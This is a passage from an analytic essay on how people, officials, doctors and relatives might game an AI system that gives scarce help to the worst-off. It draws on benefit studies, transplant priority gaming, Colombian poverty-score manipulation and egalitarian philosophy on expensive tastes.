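Two recent studies isolated the first reason, having more money, and found little or no effect on employment. *Income Effects of Disability Benefits* (Becker, Gehlen and colleagues, 2024) examined a policy change in Germany that raised benefits for new recipients without changing what they would lose by working. Using administrative data on all new recipients, the study found no significant effect on employment, which it describes as contrary to previous research.

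Britain's Personal Independence Payment also continues when people work. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios studied its 2013 introduction, and King's College London's *Study finds well-designed benefits don't discourage people from working* (2025) summarises the results. The share of people with existing mental health conditions who received benefits rose by 5.9 percentage points, but their employment didn't fall. Many people with minor physical disabilities lost benefits but didn't work more.

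The same study compared regions with different assessment providers and found that stricter assessments raised employment slightly, by 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that strict assessors may have turned away people who could work and were claiming strategically. The title of the university's summary therefore somewhat overstates the evidence, though the effect is far smaller than the 28 points for borderline applicants in the United States.

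Research on cash transfers in poorer countries suggests the same. Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no reduction in total work. They also cite evidence that some programmes affect whether people take formal or informal jobs. Officials can see formal wages much more easily, so a move to informal work may hide income without reducing it.

### When earning means losing help

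American disability insurance has a sharp cut-off, which Levere, Wittenburg and Jones call a "cash cliff" in *Can changes in disability insurance work incentives influence beneficiary employment?* (2025). In 2021, once their trial months were over, people lost the whole benefit for any month in which they earned more than $1,310. The researchers tested a gentler rule, which reduced the benefit by $1 for every $2 earned above $940. The next table applies both rules to someone with a monthly benefit of $1,035, the average among the participants.

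| Monthly earnings | Total income with the cliff | Total income with the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,035 | $1,035 |
| $940 | $1,975 | $1,975 |
| $1,300 | $2,335 | $2,155 |
| $1,400 | $1,400 | $2,205 |
| $3,010 | $3,010 | $3,010 |

Under the cliff, a person who cuts their earnings from $1,400 to $1,300 loses $100 and gets $1,035, a reimbursement rate of more than 1,000 per cent. Under the gradual rule, the rate is 50 per cent. The cliff therefore resembles the single training place in the earlier example, where Ben could gain a lot by giving up very little.

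The experiment randomly assigned 10,070 volunteers to either the gradual rule or the cliff, with 6,700 under the gradual rule. When they joined, about 58 per cent said that fear of losing their cash benefits made it difficult to work. But over the next two years, people under the gradual rule earned an average of $5,028 a year, only $74 more than those facing the cliff. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from $314 less to $462 more, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

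One group, people who had earned a little before the experiment, did respond. The share of them earning above about $15,000 a year was 4.4 percentage points higher under the gradual rule than under the cliff, where it was 11.6 per cent. This difference remained significant after correction for testing several outcomes. It is puzzling because the simplest economic model predicted no change for this group.

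The model did predict less work among people who had been earning too much to receive benefits. The gradual rule gave them over $3,000 a year in extra benefits and let them keep less of each additional dollar they earned. Their average earnings didn't fall, but with only 290 people in the group, the data can't rule out a drop of about $4,000 a year.

Levere and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak response. Only 46 per cent of the people under the gradual rule understood that earning above a threshold would reduce their benefit. More than one in five were overpaid and then owed money back, which probably made the rule harder to follow. Most importantly, 90 per cent of the volunteers said a physical or mental condition made it difficult to work. Only 2.4 per cent of those invited joined, and these volunteers were more interested in working than other beneficiaries, so the typical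 beneficiary might well have responded even less.

Other countries' rules have produced clearer responses. Ruh and Staubli (2019), in *Financial Incentives and Earnings of Disability Insurance Recipients*, found a large cluster of Austrian recipients earning just under the amount at which their benefits would fall, but estimated that earnings generally respond only weakly to financial incentives. Both can be true because crossing the threshold reduces benefits so much that even people who rarely adjust their work for money have a reason to stay below it.

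Zaresani and Olivo-Villabrille studied a reform that let disability recipients keep more of their benefit while working, in *Return-to-Work Policies' Clawback Regime and Labor Supply in Disability Insurance Programs*. Recipients who already worked then worked more, and some who had not worked started. Most of the increase came from the highest earners.

When Americans on disability insurance reach full retirement age, their disability benefit becomes a retirement benefit, and the strict limits on earnings disappear. *The Labor Supply Effects of Disability Insurance Work Disincentives* compares them with people of the same age who were not on disability insurance. The recipients' labour force participation rose relative to the others', which suggests that some had stayed out of work to avoid losing their benefits. However, these recipients were in their sixties, and younger people with decades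 of possible work ahead might respond differently.

These studies suggest that the threat of losing help discourages work more than the help itself does, but this is uncertain because Becker and colleagues contradict earlier research. They also suggest that people with the most unused ability respond most. Many of these people would probably be near the cutoff for a worst-off-first AI's help, like Omar, rather than far below it.

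### An investment game with AI-designed rules

None of these programmes used an AI system to decide who got what. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond when one does. Four players received coins in each round of a game and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. In the unequal versions, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer, sometimes only 2.

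In the first experiment, with 756 players, the researchers compared three rules written by people. The strict egalitarian rule divided the fund equally, so each coin a player put in returned only 0.4 coins to each of the four players. This gave everyone a reason to let the others contribute, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. Under the libertarian rule, each player got back 1.6 coins for every coin they put in. Contributions rose, but the players who started with little stayed far behind.

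The liberal egalitarian rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. Poorer players quickly learned to put in more. The richest player's contributions stayed flat overall, but the richest player stopped contributing when the others had only 2 coins each. The table shows the arithmetic behind this, assuming that the three poorer players each contribute both of their coins.

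| What the richest player does | Richest player's coins afterwards | Each poorer player's coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes all 10 coins | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Contributes nothing | 10 | 3.2 |
| Passes for a poorer player and contributes 2 coins | 11.2 | 3.2 |

The last row shows what would happen if people could hide their means under a rule that rewards relative effort. The richest player would appear to be contributing everything and would do better than by openly refusing to pay. This could not happen in the experiment, because the rule used each player's true number of coins.

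Koster and colleagues then trained an AI system to design a rule that players would vote for. They used neural networks that imitated human players for the training, then tested the resulting rule with new groups of people. The AI-designed rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

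The system learned to pay people according to how much they contributed relative to what they had, which favoured the poorer players. It also learned to return almost nothing to players, rich or poor, who contributed less than about half of their coins.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a second AI system on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players rather than the richest. Real people in the richest position soon stopped contributing, which shrank the shared fund and left the poorer players worse off too. Of the 736 participants, 57 per cent preferred the rule that the other AI had learned from imitations of human behaviour.

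Human rule-makers did worse than the AI. The researchers trained 61 former players as rule-makers for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 4, 63 per cent of the new players preferred the AI's rule to the humans' choices. The human rule-makers gave too little to poor players who were generous and were too lenient with rich players who held back.

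The game does not test strategic self-disempowerment, because players who held back kept their coins and nobody could get more help by receiving fewer coins at the start. The collapse of contributions is also less of a threat to an assistant with ten hours a week to give, since those hours don't depend on what Omar or Paul contributes. It would be more relevant to an AI system that divided something people had produced together, such as the income of a cooperative.

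### No documented case with an AI helper

There appears to be no documented case of people weakening themselves to get help from an AI system. In the harvesting experiments by Weidinger and colleagues, the assistant favoured the disadvantaged, but participants couldn't change how disadvantaged they were. In an experiment with phone users in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues found that people change their behaviour to influence an algorithm when money depends on it, but some of those participants earned more by looking rich.

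The lack of cases is weak evidence that people wouldn't hide or give up power to get help from an AI system. An ordinary AI assistant helps whoever is using it without comparing that person's power with other people's, so its users gain nothing by seeming weaker. A test would need an AI system that gives scarce help to the weakest, people who know this, and some way for them to hide or give up power. Researchers would also need to know each person's actual power to distinguish hidden power from lost power.

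### From possessions and jobs to power

The evidence on hiding probably carries over best. Much of what makes a person powerful, such as skills, friends and money in someone else's account, is easier to conceal than a television. An interviewer who visits Omar's home can see a car but not that he speaks Portuguese. An assistant that talks to him every day would have more chances to notice such things than an interviewer who visits every few years, though Omar would also have more chances to learn what the assistant notices.

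Celhay and colleagues found that stigma weakens when fewer people can observe the help, so people may be less embarrassed to plead weakness in a private conversation with an AI assistant. This would make it easier for Omar to lie, but it might also make Ruth more willing to admit that she has no running water.

People who respond weakly to a rule because they don't understand it may respond more strongly once they do. In the American experiment, fewer than half of the people under the gradual benefit rule understood it. An AI system could explain its own rule to everyone it serves, and Omar could ask a different AI system which of his possessions are most worth hiding.

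The figures on work are harder to apply to self-disempowerment. A person who leaves a job loses a wage but gains free time to pursue other goals, so their power may fall by less than their income, or even rise. People may also leave largely for relief from effort or pain. Giving up a driving licence or a useful friendship brings no such relief, so people willing to work less to keep a benefit might still refuse to give up other kinds of power for the same amount of help.

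## Doctors, governments and families that make others worse off

Anyone who gives up power to get help has to live with the loss, which probably deters many people from doing it. But doctors, officials and relatives can make someone else weaker, or make them look weaker. One person may then bear the loss while another gets the help.

### Hearts for the sickest patients

Waiting lists for donor organs are the clearest working example of putting the worst-off first. Patients can't share a heart, and there are too few hearts for everyone who needs one, so the American system gives priority mainly to those most likely to die while waiting.

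It is hard to tell which patients are worst off. The first national rules for heart transplants, from 1989, ranked patients largely by their treatment, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024). Patients who needed intensive care with heart-stimulating drugs, a ventilator or a mechanical pump went into the upper of two tiers, and everyone else went into the lower one. A three-tier version followed in 1999. Between 2006 and 2015 the number of patients in its top tier grew fivefold. Within that tier, deaths while waiting ranged from 4.8 per cent in one subgroup to 35.7 per cent in another.

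In October 2018 the United States moved to six levels of priority for heart transplants, called statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status still depends partly on treatment. Patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, have status 1. A balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to ease the heart's work, can qualify a patient for status 2. Stable patients with a durable pump, a long-term implant that lets them live at home, normally have status 4. Some statuses also require evidence of a failing heart, such as very low blood pressure. But doctors choose the treatment, and James and Smith note that there are no standard criteria for starting it.

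Doctors then used the treatments that brought priority much more often. James and Smith report that the use of balloon pumps as a "bridge", to keep a patient alive until a heart arrives, rose by more than 300 per cent. In one study they review, the share of transplant recipients with a balloon pump rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, found that the share on ECMO rose from 1.2 to 6.1 per cent.

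Patients with durable heart pumps lost priority for transplants, and the pumps became rarer. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, counted 80 patients with durable pumps among the 3,214 adults on the list in June 2025. Official policy recommends moving patients from temporary devices to durable ones unless there is a strong medical reason not to. The transplant network planned to give more priority, from September 2026, to patients who had lived with a durable pump for six or eight years. That rule would have moved up two people on the June 2025 list.

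The most suspicious figures are for patients with stiff hearts, thickened hearts or heart defects from birth, who generally get little benefit from mechanical support. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* (Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues, 2021) found that balloon pumps became much more common among these transplant recipients too.

| Condition | Recipients with a balloon pump before the change | After the change |
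|---|---|---|
| Stiff heart | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| Thickened heart | 9.4% | 25.2% |
| Heart defect from birth | 6.4% | 15.7% |

Hospitals could have asked for a higher status under provisions written for these conditions, but they seem to have used pumps instead. Chouairi and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have done this mainly to get the higher status, rather than for any medical benefit. Each group had only 94 to 187 recipients. The patients also did well under the new rules, with shorter waits and no change in survival after the transplant.

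If a doctor inserts a pump mainly to raise a patient's priority on the heart transplant list, the patient bears the risks of the procedure and has to stay in hospital. This disempowers the patient, since people attached to a pump can do less than they could at home. But the patient gets a heart sooner and may gladly agree. The patients who would otherwise have received that heart are made worse off and have no say in the decision.

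### Innocent explanations

Much of the increase may not be due to gaming. The percentages above describe people who received hearts, and they would have risen even if no doctor had changed anyone's treatment, because the new rules moved patients with these devices to the front of the line. But that can't be the whole explanation, because another study that James and Smith review found that hospitals also put more people with balloon pumps and ECMO on the waiting list. Differences between the patients did not fully account for that change.

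A temporary device also makes more sense when a heart is likely to arrive within weeks, and the typical wait among recipients with balloon pumps fell from 35 days to 15. Doctors can insert the pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* adds that newer technology may keep alive some very ill patients who would once have become too ill for a transplant.

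It is hard to tell whether the additional patients needed their pumps. Recipients with balloon pumps had similar recorded characteristics before and after 2018, which James and Smith take as reassurance that doctors were not gaming the system. But they also describe a study in which waiting patients with balloon pumps were about as likely to die or deteriorate as patients on high-dose heart drugs, who get lower priority (status 3). If either treatment would do, the difference in priority could easily determine which one a doctor chooses.

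The results for ECMO are just as ambiguous. Kim and colleagues found that one-year survival after a transplant rose from 69.4 to 84.0 per cent among ECMO patients, although the earlier group had only 50 people. Shorter waits, better care or doctors putting healthier patients on ECMO could explain the rise.

### Exceptions to the criteria

A hospital can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a status but whom its doctors consider just as urgent as those who do. The 2018 rules were partly meant to make exceptions less necessary, but exceptions have grown to about 30–40 per cent of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). Over the whole period from October 2018 to the end of 2023, about 21 per cent of the patients who joined the list had at least one request. That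 share varied widely by hospital, reaching 100 per cent at some.

Regional boards of transplant specialists approved 96.9 per cent of the 21,596 applications. This doesn't prove abuse, since the boards would also approve most applications if hospitals only applied for patients whose danger the standard criteria miss. But earlier studies found that patients with exceptions died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, which suggests that many were less ill than their status implied.

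The boards also have little chance to stop a bad request, because the patient gets the higher status immediately and the application typically takes three days just to reach the board. By then, a quarter of the patients had already received a heart. Among them were 115 patients whose requests the boards later rejected. Ahn and colleagues estimate that hospitals could have offered those hearts to 7,381 other candidates first.

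That figure overstates the number of people who missed out on a heart. It comes to about 64 candidates per heart, and only one of them could have received it. Within six weeks, 117 of the 7,381 had died or become too ill for a transplant, but most of those 117 would not have been next in line. The estimate also assumes that the hospitals would have accepted a lower status for their patients, when they might have run new tests and qualified them under the standard criteria.

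### Livers and laboratory values

American liver allocation once depended partly on whether a patient was in intensive care. In 2002 it switched to the MELD score, which predicts the risk of death from blood tests. A doctor who wants to help a patient can justify an intensive-care bed more easily than they can change the patient's blood test results. The committee that wrote the 2018 heart allocation rules considered a similar score. According to James and Smith, it dropped the idea because the score would take too long to develop and heart devices were changing too fast.

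Some liver patients also need exceptions, because their blood tests understate the danger they are in. Since May 2019, a national board has reviewed each request for an exception before the patient moves up the list. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that decisions became faster and approvals less frequent, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

Blood tests don't prevent cheating if doctors lie about the results. From 2012, investigators in Germany found that staff at several transplant centres had falsified data about liver patients. Some had reported dialysis that never took place, which raises the MELD score. The doctors were feigning disempowerment on their patients' behalf. They made the patients look sicker on paper without harming their health, and people with honest records at other hospitals lost out.

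### Poverty scores in Colombia

Officials can falsify records on a far larger scale. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring poor families from 0 (the poorest) to 100, based on an interview about their home, schooling, income and members. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal governments arranged the interviews and processed the answers.

In the second half of 1997, the central government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people and found that from 1998 onwards, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap kept growing.

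One municipality supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and recorded identical schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them. Each received a score of 31, and the same person entered their data. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent fell below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a national survey.

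A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it can't explain a sudden break exactly at 47. Surveys in 1997 and 2003 that didn't affect benefits show no such break. Camacho and Conover also found no sign that towns had started interviewing poorer neighbourhoods.

Winning votes was a likely motive. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in records from the six months before the next election. It tended to be smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence suggestive. Mayors could not run for consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or their own later careers. Before officials knew the formula, many had held extra interviews around election time. People often believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so officials could win favour without changing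 any answers.

By a rough calculation, officials changed the scores of about three million people between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. The changes made families look poorer without taking away anything they owned, and the officials could hope for their votes. The cost fell on poorer people who could have had more services for the same money. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that the changes may have done some good if the families were in need and the formula had missed them.

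A worst-off-first AI that relied on records from councils or clinics would have the same weakness. Even if Omar never lied to it, a councillor who wanted his vote could delete his car from the register.

### Regional governments and foreign aid

A government can also keep its own people weaker while others make up most of the revenue it loses. In the earlier example of Australian fiscal equalisation, a state kept only about $10 million of an extra $100 million in mining royalties. Suppose the mine would also pay local people $300 million in wages that they couldn't earn elsewhere. If the state government blocks the mine to avoid a political fight, its budget is only about $10 million smaller than it could have been, because equalisation makes up for the rest of the lost royalties. Residents lose the full $300 million in wages, which equalisation doesn't replace.

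Regions may also have a reason to tax less, depending on what the scheme measures. Suppose a region with a tenth of the population cuts its taxes by $100 million. If the scheme pools the taxes that regions actually collect and shares them equally per person, the region's budget falls by $10 million, its taxpayers keep $100 million, and the other regions lose $90 million. If the scheme instead bases payments on an estimate of what each region could collect at a standard tax rate, the tax cut doesn't change the payments, and the region's budget falls by the full $100 million.

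The second kind of scheme is harder to exploit, but a region can still look poorer by recording less. German states, for example, collect taxes that they share with the federal government and one another, so a state that hires fewer auditors bears only part of the loss. These are arguments about incentives, and a region that collects little tax may simply be poor or badly run.

Foreign aid can further separate the people who suffer the loss from those who benefit from the help. Suppose a government withdraws the $10 million it spends on rural clinics, and donors who can't bear to see the clinics close replace $8 million of it. The villagers are $2 million worse off, and at a reimbursement rate of 80 per cent they would never have chosen this for themselves. The ministers gain because they don't use the clinics and now have $10 million to spend on something else.

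Donors may threaten to stop paying, but they again face the Samaritan's dilemma, and here a refusal would punish the villagers rather than the ministers. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* extends the usual model of the dilemma to aid that passes through large organisations and affects people besides the intended recipient. It analyses how aid can entrench a corrupt government or worsen social conflict. The argument is theoretical, so it does not show how common these harms are.

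### Relatives and captors

The villagers' problem can also arise within a family. Suppose Ruth depends on her nephew Leo, who takes any extra help she gets. Ten people share the AI system's help, so the reimbursement rate r is 90 per cent. If Leo takes away her phone and wheelchair, reducing her power by 2 units, the system sends 1.8 units of extra help, which Leo keeps, and Ruth is left 2 units worse off.

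Ruth would never do this to herself, because filling from the bottom always returns less than the person gave up. Leo's decision depends on how much he cares about her. Let a be the weight he gives to her loss, where 0 means that he doesn't care at all and 1 means that he minds it as much as a loss of his own. If he can keep all the extra help and use it as well as she could, weakening her pays him whenever

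r > a

If ten people share the help, a nephew has a reason to weaken Ruth unless he gives her losses at least nine-tenths of the weight he gives his own. If two people share it, half the weight is enough. Most relatives care about things this calculation leaves out, and they also have to fear the police. But the formula shows that a reimbursement rate below 100 per cent, which keeps people from being tempted to destroy their own power, doesn't protect their dependants.

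Some real cases come close to this. In 2011 a landlord in Philadelphia found four mentally disabled adults locked in a basement. Their captor, who had been collecting their disability benefits, later received a life sentence. She kept them weak so that they could not leave with their benefits. She did not have to weaken them to make them eligible, because they were already disabled.

Dee Dee Blanchard, an American mother who died in 2015, went further. For years she told doctors and charities that her daughter, who could walk, had muscular dystrophy and other serious illnesses. The girl used a wheelchair and underwent operations she didn't need, and a charity built the family a house. Money was probably not the only motive, since parents who invent illnesses for their children often want sympathy and attention. Crimes like these become known because they are extreme, so they don't show how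 often relatives do something similar on a smaller scale.

Families can also use dependants without harming them. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotal reports of Colombian families "borrowing and lending children", presumably because a family's score depended partly on who lived in the home.

The Heitzig–Potham system can guard against someone like Leo because its estimate of Ruth's power accounts for what other people are likely to do. If it correctly predicts that Leo will take whatever she gets, sending her more won't raise its score, while calling a social worker would raise it substantially. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that the system would be especially unlikely to give people the means to harm others. These safeguards would fail if Leo convinced the system that he was a devoted carer.

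Leo could also use Ruth as a hostage. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, and Leo threatens to take away Ruth's last choice unless the system drops its other work and does what he wants. With inequality aversion ξ = 10, the system would sacrifice gains to as many as 1,023 other people to prevent her loss. This assumes that the system treats the threat as credible, has no other way to protect her, and doesn't predict that giving in will invite more threats. Giving more weight to the weakest person lets whoever controls that person demand more.

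### Groups that share what they have

A family can also gain by deciding who owns what, without weakening or deceiving anyone. In the earlier example of filling from the bottom, Ruth had 2 units of power, Omar 4, Ines 9 and Paul 12, and the system had 6 units of help to give. Suppose Ines and Paul marry and can transfer power to each other, for instance as money. Ines puts everything in Paul's name, and he pays for whatever she wants.

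| What Ines and Paul do | Ruth | Omar | Ines and Paul together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Ines transfers 5 units to Paul | 5.33 | 5.33 | 22.33 |
| Ines transfers all 9 units to Paul | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| They invent a third person with no power | 4 | 4 | 25 |

*Real power after the system has given its help, with the invented person's share going to the couple.*

Every document that Ines shows the system after the transfer is genuine. The system wrongly assumes that Paul won't share. A better behaviour model could predict that he will pay for her, but the standard formula makes this difficult. When Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chance of reaching a goal, they average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. Paul's wish to support Ines would be only one possibility among many, unless the model treated sharing between spouses as a social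 norm.

The system could compare whole households instead, but then people could gain by changing who belongs to a household. Suppose six poor relatives live together and have 1 unit of power each. If the system compares household totals, it counts them as having 6 units and gives all the help to Ruth and Omar. If they register as six separate households, they get all 6 units of help and each ends with 2. In this case, registering separately gives the system more accurate information, since each relative really is weaker than Ruth.

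Using averages would treat the six relatives correctly from the start, but it would also reward people for adding weak members to their households. If, before his marriage, Paul registered two relatives who had no power and lived elsewhere, his household's average would fall from 12 units to 4. The system would then give the household 2.4 units of help, leaving Ruth and Omar with 4.8 each instead of 6.

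| What the system compares | How a group can get more help |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Put everything in one member's name, or invent people |
| Household totals | Register as several households |
| Household averages | Register weak people as members |

Sharing can also make people behave better. In the evening-course example, each of ten people skipped the course because it took 1 unit of effort and its benefit was split among all ten, leaving them only 0.3 units each. If four of the ten are a family that cares equally about all its members, each course brings the family 1.2 units, which is more than the effort it takes, so all four will take it. If everyone who receives help belongs to one such family, nobody in it gains by hiding power either, because any extra help would be taken from the rest of the family.

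### Counting what people can do together

Heitzig and Potham base their aggregate on individuals alone, but they mention in a footnote that a system could also measure the collective power of every possible group, meaning the group's ability to reach goals its members might share. They don't work out the consequences. One practical problem is the number of groups. Four people can form 15, counting each person alone as a group, and thirty people can form more than a billion.

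One simple version would add a term for each group to the sum inside P. Suppose Ruth has 2 bits, Omar has 3 and ξ = 1. If they act independently, together they have 5 bits, because each of her choices can be combined with each of his. When the sum includes only individuals, a small gain counts twice as much if it goes to Ruth as it would if it went to Omar. Adding a term for the pair still favors Ruth but lowers the ratio to 1.8, because help to either of them also strengthens the pair.

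Collective power matters more when two people can do things together that neither can do alone. Suppose Lena and Max have only 1 bit each, but each holds one of the two keys to a workshop where together they can make any of 64 things. As a pair they have 6 bits. If the system counts only individual power and assumes that neither would turn a key for the other, both seem weaker than Ruth, and an extra bit for Lena counts twice as much as one for Ruth.

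Adding terms for all the groups that these three people can form reduces that ratio to about 1.3, assuming that one more bit for a person adds one bit to every group they belong to. Lena still comes before Ruth because the sum still includes Lena's own term. So if Lena and Max had split the keys to look weak, they would still gain priority over Ruth.

To put Ruth first, the system would have to count Lena and Max as a pair instead of individually. That would be reasonable as long as they cooperated. But if Max took both keys and locked Lena out, the pair would still appear to have 6 bits, and Lena would get no help.

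## Expensive tastes and responsibility for chosen weakness

If Omar sells his car to get more help, the formula for P treats him the same as a neighbour who could never afford one. Ruth, who loses hours to him, might reasonably say that he should live with his decision. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar complaint against people who need more than others because of tastes they acquired on purpose.

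### Champagne tastes

One view of equality is that everyone should have equal welfare, meaning that they should enjoy their lives equally or get what they want to an equal degree. To test this view, Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to go into politics, one is a sculptor who works in costly materials, and one is a poet with humble needs. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he has to leave the playboy more than the poet. Dworkin expects most people to accept a larger share for the blind child but not for someone with "champagne tastes". The politician and the sculptor fall in between.

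The playboy has what philosophers call an expensive taste, a preference that takes more resources than usual to satisfy. Grand ambitions raise a similar problem. Suppose Jack and Jill have equal means and enjoy their days equally, but Jack believes that with enough money he could explain the origin of the universe, so his life seems poor to him by comparison. This hardly justifies taking money from Jill. Dworkin argues that only reasonable regrets should count, and that nobody can reasonably regret not having more than a fair share. But then we have to know what a fair share is before we can compare how well people's lives have gone, so equal welfare can't be what makes a share fair. Dworkin would instead equalise resources, including physical and mental abilities, and would generally not compensate people for their tastes.

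John Rawls also opposed compensating people for expensive tastes. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes his example of one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls would give the second person nothing extra, because people have some part in forming their preferences and can take responsibility for them. He also thought it unfair to make people who had adjusted their tastes to their means pay for those who had not.

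Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote about effort. Rawls opposed rewarding people for working harder, because their willingness to try depends partly on natural ability and nobody can separate the two. So he holds wine lovers fully responsible for a taste that is only partly their own, but gives hard workers no credit for effort that is also partly their own. A worst-off-first AI could easily be inconsistent in the same way. If it gave people no credit for the effort they put into building their power, it would need a reason to hold them fully responsible for losing it.

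### Choice or bad luck

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, keeps welfare as the measure but equalises people's chances of getting it. He uses a diagram of every life a person could lead from the start of adulthood, with the satisfaction each would probably bring. Two people have equal opportunity if their best options are worth the same, their second-best options are worth the same, and so on down the list. If one of them then gambles and loses, equality doesn't require anyone to make up the loss.

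Equal options aren't enough if some people are worse at using them. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson imagines that making the prudent choice requires a calculation, which one person does easily, another finds painful and a third can't do at all. Arneson would adjust for such differences, so that everyone who is as prudent as we can reasonably expect them to be has the same prospects. Guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory pension saving make this kind of adjustment, since they mainly help people who are inattentive or short-sighted. By this standard, if Omar lost his savings because he couldn't understand a contract, his loss would be at least partly bad luck.

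Cohen also separates choice from luck, but doesn't think welfare is all that matters. He describes a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms move well but hurt badly after he uses them. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking how unhappy he was, so they care about more than welfare. They would also pay for a medicine to stop the pain, although he can already move his arms, so they care about more than abilities. Cohen thinks the two misfortunes are alike in that the man couldn't avoid either.

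Most of Cohen's examples concern tastes, but Cohen sees no moral difference between irresponsibly acquiring an expensive taste and irresponsibly losing a valuable resource, and thinks that people who recklessly failed to develop their abilities have no claim to compensation either. That would cover both Omar's selling the car and skipping the evening course. Cohen means only that other people don't have to pay for such choices, not that the people who make them deserve criticism.

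If someone couldn't have avoided a disadvantage but could overcome it now, Cohen would normally help them overcome it rather than compensate them for leaving it in place. The assistant would first offer lessons to someone who never had a chance to learn to use a computer, unless teaching them would take more resources than doing the work for them.

According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen later stopped believing that all chosen disadvantages should go without compensation, and made an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement about what is valuable. Suppose Paul takes up photography because he thinks it worthwhile, and it happens to cost far more than fishing. His bad luck is the price of cameras, and asking him to give up photography would mean asking him to act against his own judgement.

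The same reasoning could protect some people who choose to be weaker. A daughter who leaves her job to nurse her father gives up power for something she values, whereas Omar sold his car to get the assistant's attention. An AI system would have to know their reasons to treat the two differently.

### The surfers of Malibu

Rawls remarked in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu would have to support themselves and would not be entitled to public money. He suggested counting leisure among the goods a society distributes. People who refuse to work would then be credited with a working day's worth of extra leisure, which he proposed to treat as equal to everything the least advantaged workers have. Surfers would therefore not count among the worst off, however little they earned.

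Philippe Van Parijs disagreed in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), which defends a basic income for everyone, partly on the ground that good jobs are scarce and valuable assets that others would like to have. On this view, a surfer who leaves a job to somebody else gives up an equal claim to that asset and should get a share of its value in return. Van Parijs's later book, reviewed in *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), defines a basic income as one that the government pays to each full member of society "even if she is not willing to work".

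David Piachaud, a professor of social policy, objects that this ignores the difference between people who choose to be unemployed and people who can't find work. BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income, published a reply. People who can't find work would prefer a job to their free time, so the same payment leaves them worse off than the surfer.

A power measure that counts options leads to the same conclusion about surfers as Rawls, though for a different reason. A surfer who could start a well-paid job next month has that option as well as free time, so the Heitzig–Potham measure would usually rank this surfer above Ruth. Effective empowerment ignores unused options, so it could make the same surfer look very weak. After twenty years on the beach, the surfer might no longer be able to get a good job, and would then really be weak as a result of a choice.

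If an AI system followed Van Parijs and gave everyone an equal share of its help, nobody would gain by looking weak. But in the example with four neighbours, Ruth would again end with 3.5 units of power instead of 6.

### Costly goals and the power formula

Under the standard Heitzig–Potham formula, acquiring an expensive taste brings no extra help. Its neutrality axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are. Wanting something more intensely makes no difference either, because no goal can contribute more than 1 to the sum. Heitzig and Potham note that this rules out "utility monsters", imaginary people whose enormous desires would justify giving them everything.

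Expensive tastes return in the variant that learns what each person wants, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a middle way between their system and an ordinary assistant. It would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by probability:

equal weights: I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

learned weights: I = log₂ (N × Σ p C^ζ)

Here p is the probability that the person has a given goal, and N is the number of goals on the list. Multiplying by N raises every score by the same amount, so the two formulas agree when the system has learned nothing and every p is 1/N.

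Suppose the list has eight goals, of which Omar can reach four for certain and Ruth three. If ζ = 2 and the system has no information about what they want, Omar has 2 bits and Ruth has 1.58. Then Omar comes to love ocean sailing, which is on the list but out of his reach. The system learns this, gives sailing a probability of one half, and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven goals.

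| What happens | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Omar at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Omar sets his heart on ocean sailing | 2 | 1.19 |
| Omar instead throws away two of his four options | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth at the start | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Ruth sets her heart on gardening, which she can already do | 1.58 | 2.36 |

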